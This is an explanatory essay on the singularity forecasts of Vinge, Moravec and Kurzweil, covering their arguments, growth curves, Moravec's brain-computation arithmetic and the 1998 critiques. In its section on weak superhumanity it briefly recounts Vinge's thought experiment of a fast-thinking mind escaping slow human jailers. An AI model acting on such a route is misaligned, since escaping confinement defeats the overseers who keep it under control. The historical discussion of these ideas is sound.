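# The near-term singularity predictions of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil, and whether models of AI's social effects would survive them

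## What is the technological singularity, and who predicted it would come soon?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world faster, or more deeply, than earlier models can describe. Writers disagree about the definition, and some use the word for any stretch of very rapid technical change. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to attach near dates to the idea. Each forecast that machines would match and then surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but they relied on different arguments and were often dating different events.

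### Von Neumann and Good

The term "singularity" entered print in a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), published the year after von Neumann died. In one sentence, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word, and the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. That meaning fits the idea rather well, though Ulam doesn't indicate how literally von Neumann meant it.

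Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) then explained how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

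Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one well above human level, so his short argument explains what would happen after someone built one, but not how to build it. It also assumes that each machine can improve on itself by a worthwhile amount, an assumption that later writers tried to test with formal models. Good could only guess at the design of the first machine, which he thought would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess what principles its successors would use, because ultraintelligent machines would design them and he saw no way to know.

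In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades, but nobody had built one by the end of the century.

### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction, raised the idea of a technological singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983. His main text on it is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He knew that earlier forecasts had failed. The writer Charles Platt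 had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Hans Moravec built robots with computer vision at Carnegie Mellon University. His main texts are the books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot*, and the article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which is more or less a chapter of *Robot*. The article predicts that cheap machines will have the processing power and memory of a human brain in the 2020s. *Robot* also predicts machines with human-level intelligence by 2040 and machines far beyond that level by 2050.

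Ray Kurzweil is an inventor of electronic keyboards and reading machines for blind people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases these predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage builds the tools for the next.

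These three dates refer to different events. Vinge's window is for the arrival of intelligence greater than human, while Moravec's 2020s are for hardware. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between a machine that equals a person and the singularity, whereas Vinge had "little doubt" that more intelligent beings could follow human-equivalent machines "shortly thereafter".

### Three claims under one word

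Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that people were mashing separate theses into "Singularity paste". He sorted the theses into schools, each with a moderate core claim and a stronger claim held by its more enthusiastic advocates (Yudkowsky, 2007).

One school of thought is accelerating change. It holds that technology feeds on itself, so people who expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few will underestimate what's coming. In the strong version, technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in this school.

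Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits.

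Yudkowsky calls the remaining school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and names Vinge as its advocate. This school holds that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that no one can forecast this future. A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. By the same reasoning, a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do.

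Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster assumes that the future stays predictable after that point, and that progress keeps its old pace when much faster minds take over the research. Of the three men, Kurzweil is the most open to this objection, since he dates human-level AI to 2029 and then keeps extrapolating to 2045.

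This classification sorts claims well but people less neatly, since Vinge fits more than one category. He treats the failure of prediction as the mark of the singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He expects a runaway to lead to that point, as greater-than-human intelligence speeds up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He quotes Good at length and says Good "captured the essence of the runaway". Of the three forecasters, Vinge best fits the phrase "intelligence explosion". He considers superhuman intelligence essential, and thinks that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. But his dates come largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is an accelerating-change argument.

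Yudkowsky's list does not include Moravec. Moravec's 1998 article does not use the word "singularity", and he argues mainly from the growth of computing, as Kurzweil does. He compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, and he compares computing power to a flood rising over it. At the 1998 rate, he expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century. His account does not require a sudden surge at the end. It includes some feedback, because computer-aided design helped engineers bring out new computers faster, but this is ordinary for an industry that improves its own tools.

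The term is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. This makes sense if the singularity means accelerating change, but it is much harder to reconcile with Vinge's definition.

### Kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in a fixed time, however large it already is. It grows faster than exponentially when each doubling takes less time than the last. Shrinking doubling times lead to an infinite value at some date only if they shrink quickly enough. The table follows three imaginary quantities that all start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. The last three columns give the years in which they complete each doubling.

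| Doublings completed | Size reached | Exponential: every doubling takes 10 years | Faster than exponential: 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ … years | Hyperbolic: 10, 5, 2½, 1¼ … years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 22.8 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 29.3 | 19.98 |
| 1,000 | a number with 302 digits | 10,000 | 74.9 | just short of 20 |

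In the fourth column the *n*th doubling takes 10/*n* years. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. In the hyperbolic column each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times 10 + 5 + 2½ + … add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 20. The quantity after *t* years is 20/(20 − *t*), which has no value at *t* = 20, and this is the only curve with a singularity in the mathematical sense.

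In exponential growth, a quantity's yearly increase is proportional to its size, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the increase is proportional to the square of the size, so the percentage rate doubles whenever the quantity does. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so even if a hyperbolic curve fits real data well, growth must depart from it before the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

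These curves are hard to tell apart in practice, because the last two columns agree exactly for the first two doublings. By Moravec's figures, computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two. He puts the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and labels the curve "faster than exponential". In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg tried to fit a hyperbola to the same data and reported that it "seems to be just superexponential". So even in 1998, with doubling times still falling, the hardware record did not point to a date when computing power would become infinite.

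Vinge calls the event "an exponential runaway", which is imprecise. An exponential curve has no special date, because every stretch of it looks the same when rescaled. He describes generations of machines arriving at ever shorter intervals, which belongs in one of the last two columns, and his argument does not require growth to become infinite.

### Moore's law, and why hardware is not intelligence

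Moore's law is the observation, made by the engineer Gordon Moore, that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing, which is the trend the forecasts depend on. Moravec's curve tracks this price by measuring how many MIPS (millions of instructions per second) $1,000 bought. It covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators built decades before the first chip. Moravec could therefore accept that one generation of components was nearing its limits and still expect the trend to continue, because new kinds of component had taken over before. Moore himself doubted that a singularity would come.

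If the trend continues, it will produce brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer with enough speed and memory, by some estimate, to do what a brain does. Moravec put the requirement at about 100 million MIPS. Human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, also needs the right programs. Even predicting when the hardware will arrive requires several estimates, which Grace (2015) lists as the price of computing, how fast that price falls, how much computing a brain's work requires, and how much anyone is likely to pay.

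Researchers already disagreed about how long the programs would take when Moravec began. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and wanted theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, later suspected, similarly, that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's law alone would not solve. Vinge thought it foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before the hardware existed, but he also expected the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so the machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain.

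Moravec held that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". As evidence, he noted that most AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 and made poor progress, but in the 1990s their machines sped up and programs began to read text and recognise speech. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this generalised. He replied that many researchers had avoided chess, vision, and speech and handwriting recognition because these fields seemed limited by processor speed. Those researchers had chosen problems limited by how much knowledge a program had, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received enormous computers overnight, but he did not think this described the situation in 1998.

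Another respondent, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, guessed that an engineer could match Deep Blue's power by adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer, and that the resulting machine would not be limited to chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

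## Why did Vinge expect superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030?

In a short *Omni* piece of January 1983, Vinge argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, society will go through a transition as strange as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Wikipedia article *Technological singularity*). In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made his full case for an early date in the 1993 NASA paper.

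### The argument in six steps

Vinge wrote the paper as a loose essay, but his reasoning comes down to this:

1. People could reach superhuman intelligence in at least four ways. They could build intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up". Interfaces could become so close that a person and a computer amount to one superhuman mind. Or biologists could improve the human brain.
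2. All of these except the biological route depend largely on computer hardware, which has improved steadily for decades.
3. If hardware keeps improving, machines will have the raw power of a brain within a few decades, and the software will follow.
4. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning the work would only ensure that someone else gets there first.
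5. Superhuman intelligence will therefore probably arrive within thirty years, or at any rate between 2005 and 2030.
6. Once greater-than-human minds do the research, progress will speed up, including progress in making still greater minds.

A reader could accept the date and still doubt the sudden acceleration, as several critics did in 1998. The dates don't quite match, since thirty years from 1993 is 2023 but the predicted range extends to 2030.

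The number of routes gave Vinge another reason for confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 30% chance of success by 2030. If the four chances are independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. But the three computer routes all need the same hardware. If they succeed or fail together, they count as one route, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. So the variety helps his case less than it seems to. He nevertheless gave it more weight later. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of projects one of the strongest arguments for the singularity and estimated that hundreds of thousands of researchers were contributing, many without knowing it.

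Vinge argued only briefly that bans would fail, claiming that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into a machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival. Competition explains well enough why a country that stopped alone would lose out, but not why governments that all feared the result could not agree on a ban and enforce it. He still thought people had some influence, comparing them to someone who sets off an avalanche and can choose where to start it, though perhaps not wisely.

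### Where the dates come from

For the hardware trend, Vinge cites Moravec's *Mind Children* and does no calculation of his own. The closest the paper comes to one is its account of an August 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most of the participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's power. That gives a range of 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside it, though he doesn't say that he took his dates from this estimate. He expected software to lag behind hardware, which was a reason to start the window a little later than 2002, but it should also have pushed the end past 2032.

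Some of the other participants thought Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was too high, and that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Others thought it was too low, because they suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings, or 15 years, which gives 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, which gives 2042. As long as the exponential trend continues, the forecast can therefore tolerate a very bad estimate of the brain, since a ten-million-fold error moves the date by only 35 years.

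Alexander Chislenko, one of the writers and researchers whom Robin Hanson invited to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998, doubted that such a trend should be trusted. He wrote that forecasters had been excited first by population growth and then by energy use, and both had slowed down. They turned next to expansion into space, but before that could slow down too, they moved on to computer memory and speed. He also thought that hardware would be of little use without better designs. If programmers could model a small insect's intelligence now, a millionfold improvement in hardware would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge agreed that people fix on whatever is growing fastest, but thought hardware deserved special attention because it had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

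### Why progress would speed up

Vinge compared three ways of solving problems to argue that change would be fast. Natural selection tests a design by building it, and animals with bad designs die, so "the world acts as its own simulator". People can test ideas in their heads. Someone who wants to cross a river can imagine using a log, a raft or a rope, and reject the bad ideas without trying them. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected machines to run the same kind of simulation much faster than brains do, and concluded that the resulting change would be as radical as the step from animals to people.

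Vinge expected the event that started the singularity to surprise even the researchers involved. He said he had only analogies for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. He predicted that developments people had thought were a million years away would probably come within the next century.

The analogy joins two rather different changes. People overtook natural selection by running trials in the mind instead of in the world, whereas on Vinge's account machines would run trials in the mind faster than people do. Faster thinking shortens only the part of a problem that consists of thinking. If a research project takes ten months of thought and ten months of waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks a million times faster finishes it in ten months instead of twenty. To get the acceleration Vinge describes, machines would have to simulate the world well enough to skip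 most experiments.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished a better mind from a human-equivalent mind that runs at high speed, which he called "weak superhumanity". He introduced the idea to explain why nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner could think for a year while 32 seconds passed for the jailers, and would surely find "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside.

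Strongly superhuman minds would differ from human minds in quality, though Vinge admitted that he could not describe the difference precisely. He asked what would happen if someone made a dog think enormously faster: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many speeds, some far faster than speech or writing, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed weak superhumanity, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

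This distinction weakens his argument about speed. Faster simulation only makes a mind faster, which is weak superhumanity. To go further, the fast minds must discover how to build better ones, and the dog example shows that speed alone won't ensure this. Vinge seems to have regarded the extra step as easy. In *Wired* in 1995, in a passage included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that if people ever made machines as smart as themselves, it was "only a small leap" to imagine smarter ones soon afterwards. He gives little reason to think the leap is small, though the dog comparison doesn't prove him wrong, because people, unlike dogs, can study how minds work.

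### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge suspected that intelligence amplification (IA), his name for better networks and closer human-computer interfaces, was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. He thought that building up from a human mind ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in people. IA was also already happening, mostly unnoticed. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

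Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to find out whether a team could beat either alone. He also wanted office networks that made a group of people more effective than its members, for instance by separating each person's expertise from their ego. He discussed linking computers directly to the brain as well. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, and a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He suggested using animal embryos to test whether a brain could grow around such a web if it was present from the start.

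Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list, and in the NASA paper he added that it might bring about the singularity first. That last remark is missing from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version he published in *Whole Earth Review* later the same year.

He writes in the paper that he had hoped amplification would be safer than AI, but was disappointed. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also have aggression that evolved over millions of years, which a machine designed from scratch might lack. Twelve years later he was more favourable to amplification. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, argued that amplified researchers might be able to keep up with events near the runaway and keep some control over them. He still thought bans were futile,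 so he wanted public research to balance secret military research.

### What could prevent it

Vinge allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all". He thought there might never be a singularity if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right in their arguments against thinking machines, or if neurons were as powerful as the most pessimistic people at the workshop supposed. Citing Penrose and Searle is a little odd, since they were objecting to machine minds and Vinge's biological route doesn't need one.

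In the case of the powerful neurons, the factor of ten billion would delay superhuman intelligence only until 2042 if the hardware trend continued. Vinge did not expect the trend to last that long by itself, because each generation of chips is harder to design than the last. He thought engineers could keep going only by automating more of the design work. If machines never became clever enough to help, he expected the hardware curves to level off visibly in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. He wrote that this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

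In 1998 Vinge proposed another obstacle, that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. He named this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He was imagining how an analyst in 2050 might explain why the singularity never came, and did not claim that the law was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

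A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so under this rule each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to the software's score. Suppose that hardware power doubles every 18 months, that the software's score starts at 10, and that each doubling adds 1.

| Years | Hardware, compared with the start | Software score | Gain in software over the last 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | |
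| 15 | 1,024 | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | about 1 million | 30 | 50% |
| 45 | about 1 billion | 40 | 33% |
| 60 | about 1 trillion | 50 | 25% |

In sixty years the hardware becomes a trillion times more powerful, while the software becomes only five times more effective. The fivefold figure depends on the starting score, which is arbitrary. Software that started at 100 would reach 140, an improvement of only 40%. Whatever the starting score, exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in software effectiveness, so the percentage gains keep shrinking.

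By itself this would only delay superhuman intelligence, which would arrive after sixty years if it needed a score of 50. In Vinge's later versions it fails to arrive, because hardware stops improving too. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, reasoned that physicists and materials scientists need good software for their own research, so their work would eventually falter and hardware progress would level off. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, added an economic cause: large software projects would fail so badly that nobody could make use of faster chips, customers would stop asking for them, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's law would then fail even though physics still allowed smaller components. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

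### The 1998 dispute over speed

The commentators in Hanson's discussion objected less to Vinge's window than to how quickly he expected change to follow. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might appear sometime in the next billion years and make a world that is very hard to imagine. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, complained that Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and the transformed world within a few years after that. He wanted an argument for this timing and could find only the comparison with natural selection, which he read as a claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved.

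Hanson saw two problems with Vinge's claim if progress means something economists can measure, such as growth in world output. Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while human brains ran at the same speed. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but growth hardly sped up. Even if the claim were true, Vinge would need to say how much extra progress a given increase in speed would bring.

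In an earlier comment, Hanson had argued that faster calculation is a one-time saving. If an economy is growing at 4% a year and quicker thinking cuts costs and raises output by 20%, it reaches every later level of output about four and a half years sooner but still grows at 4%. Raising the growth rate permanently would require continual further savings.

Hanson's historical objections are weaker than they look. The first shows that growth can speed up without faster brains, which Vinge never denied. The second concerns a period when people still did most of the thinking, so faster computers sped up only part of the work, whereas Vinge was describing machines that do all of it. Hanson's demand for a rate is harder to meet, because the step from animals to humans is a single example and gives no figure for the next step.

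Max More, a philosopher who wrote about transforming human beings through technology, accepted the prospect of human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow, since people already have human-level intelligence and haven't designed anything smarter. He thought a machine that reasoned at a human level but very fast would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for its experiments to finish. He expected a handful of such machines to make little difference, and millions working together to bring rapid improvements but not a sudden break with the past.

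More was even less convinced that a superintelligence would change everything within days or weeks. He argued that it would need money and the cooperation of companies, people and other machines, most of them slower than itself. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before reorganising their work enough to become visibly more productive. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great improvements in intelligence perhaps taking decades or even centuries.

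On the speed of the transition, Vinge referred More to the answer he had given another commentator, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that answer, Vinge restated his comparison between natural selection, human thought and machines, and said only that it made a very rapid change "plausible". Hanson thought this merely repeated the 1993 paper. He credited Vinge with admitting that the change might be slower, but said Vinge still needed to provide an analysis. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be far safer. He listed a sudden takeoff during an arms race among the few really deadly possibilities, with two states each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently.

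Vinge remarked that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the jump from there to superintelligence. He then used much of his reply to More to imagine a world in which even human-level AI never arrived, and Murphy's Counterpoint first appears there. This was a generous way to argue, but it left More's main question, why AIs should succeed where human researchers had not, largely unanswered.

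### Did he change his mind?

Vinge kept the same dates for the rest of his life but became more cautious about whether the singularity would happen. In 1993 he wrote that if the singularity was possible at all, human competitiveness made it inevitable. By 1998 he preferred to treat it as one scenario among several, though one of the likelier ones. In April 2005 he advised an audience of computer professionals not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", although he had based his own dates largely on a trend. That September he said the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario in view. He repeated the second claim in 2007 and 2010. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because someone who gave catastrophe a 50% chance, the singularity 30% and everything else 20% could agree with it.

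Vinge still thought the transition could be very fast. In 2005 he defined a hard takeoff as a transition that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years. He put Moravec and Kurzweil in the soft camp, and said there were reasons to think a hard takeoff plausible and even likely. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. In the passage that Gizmodo quoted, he based this possibility partly on the rise of humans among the animals, as he had before, and partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet in minutes in 2003. The worm shows how fast software can copy itself, but it isn't an example of software becoming more intelligent, which is the part that More and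 Hanson had doubted.

When friends asked Vinge in 2010 whether the singularity was on schedule, he answered that he still expected it between 2005 and 2030, and that computer hardware seemed to be keeping to Moravec's curve. He thought that if AI researchers didn't achieve everything the optimists had hoped for, the problems they couldn't solve would be "revelations in themselves". Vinge died in 2024, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, six years before the end of his predicted range.

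## How did Moravec calculate when computers would match the brain?

Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec, who used it to estimate when computers would match the brain. Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does, then projected the falling price of computing forward to the year when $1,000 would buy that much. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, and most of the debate since has been about whether the date for sufficient hardware helps predict when machines will be as intelligent as humans.

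### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already programmed computers to do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and he had spent decades writing programs that do similar work for robots. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals about edges and movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec reasoned as follows:

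1. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections for each image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. That makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

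Steps 1 to 3 concern only the retina, and Moravec knew the programming side first-hand. Step 4 is much shakier, even on his own measurements. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, making a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres 30,000 times larger, not 100,000 times as he estimated. To get his ratio, the retina would need an area of only 0.3 square centimetres, which is just about consistent with his description.

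A year later, Moravec's *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots* used different measurements. He now took the retina to be about two centimetres across, but counted only its image-processing circuitry, a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, and not the light-sensing cells. He estimated that this layer weighs 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, and he rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS. If he had counted the full thickness of this wider retina, the ratio would have been about 10,000 and the answer about 10 million MIPS. Step 4 is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even if the rest of the brain works like the retina.

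In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is representative of the whole brain. The retina has to be flat to do its job, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. Sandberg also preferred to compare the two by number of neurons. The retina has about 10⁸ and the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹², which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, but he seems to have got this backwards, because a smaller ratio reduces the requirement to 1 to 10 million MIPS.

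Sandberg's other estimate is a hundred times Moravec's. He assumed that the cortex contains roughly 100 million columns, each a group of about 100 neurons that acts as one unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and a computer needs one instruction to handle each signal, matching the cortex requires 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS.

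Moravec did not think that counting signals measured anything useful: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." He defended using volume instead on the grounds that one large neuron uses about as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so evolution should get as much computing as it can out of each unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He granted that extrapolating from the retina could give too high a figure, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed unusually dense computing into it. The figure could also be too low, because the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, may have evolved better solutions.

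Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suspected that microtubules, protein structures inside each neuron, also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina achieves, so he had already counted whatever goes on inside its cells. This is a real advantage of his method over Sandberg's, since it doesn't depend on a theory of how neurons work. But the reply covers only the retina. If microtubules did more computing in the cortex than in the eye, Moravec would have missed it. (Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, saw no evidence that they compute anything anywhere.)

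The estimate also depends on very efficient software. A computer running 10¹⁴ instructions a second would have 1,000 instructions each second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He meant the figure for programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Vision researchers had written such programs for detecting edges, but nobody had written them for most of what a brain does.

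### Chess as a check

Moravec looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, which roughly matched world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that the result supported his estimate.

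The chess match would have supported almost any estimate of the brain's computing power, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain is worth 10¹⁰ MIPS, as Sandberg calculated, his efficiency would be one part in 3,000, which sounds no less plausible. Moravec put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one part in 10¹⁴ of his figure for the whole brain. Since efficiency can vary that much from task to task, a chess match is not a useful test of these estimates.

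### When would $1,000 buy it?

Moravec estimated that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power, and that their successors would pass it in about ten years. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI. A supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, physicists wanted it for calculations that nothing else could do, and there were already "millions of inexpensive original-model humans". He thought nobody would have a good reason to build a human-like machine until it was cheaper than a person, and he suggested a price of roughly $1,000 for its "brain".

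David Villa replied that it would be worth spending $20 million just to prove that human-level AI was possible. He suggested that a slightly larger sum might buy a machine beyond human level, which could help design cheaper and better ones. Moravec thought the cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that much money saw the need. He also pointed out that computing power grows only in proportion to spending, but exponentially with time. He was content to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

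The $1,000 condition affects the date more than any plausible correction to the brain estimate. Cutting the price from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or about 14 doublings. That takes 14 years at the fastest rate Moravec reported and 29 years at the slowest postwar rate, so a sponsor willing to pay supercomputer prices could have had the hardware that much earlier than a household.

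The remaining input is the doubling time. Moravec wrote that an AI program typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, and a year later a $1,600 laptop had as much. Going from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. The table shows the resulting date for three estimates of the brain's computing power. One of them, 30 million MIPS, is what his 1998 dimensions give for a retina of a full square centimetre.

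| Computing needed | Doublings from 500 MIPS | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million MIPS | 15.9 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg) | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

A hundredfold error in the brain estimate adds 6.6 doublings, or seven to thirteen years. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two adds almost eighteen years in Moravec's row. The date therefore depends more on whether the chip industry keeps up its pace than on the argument about neurons and columns.

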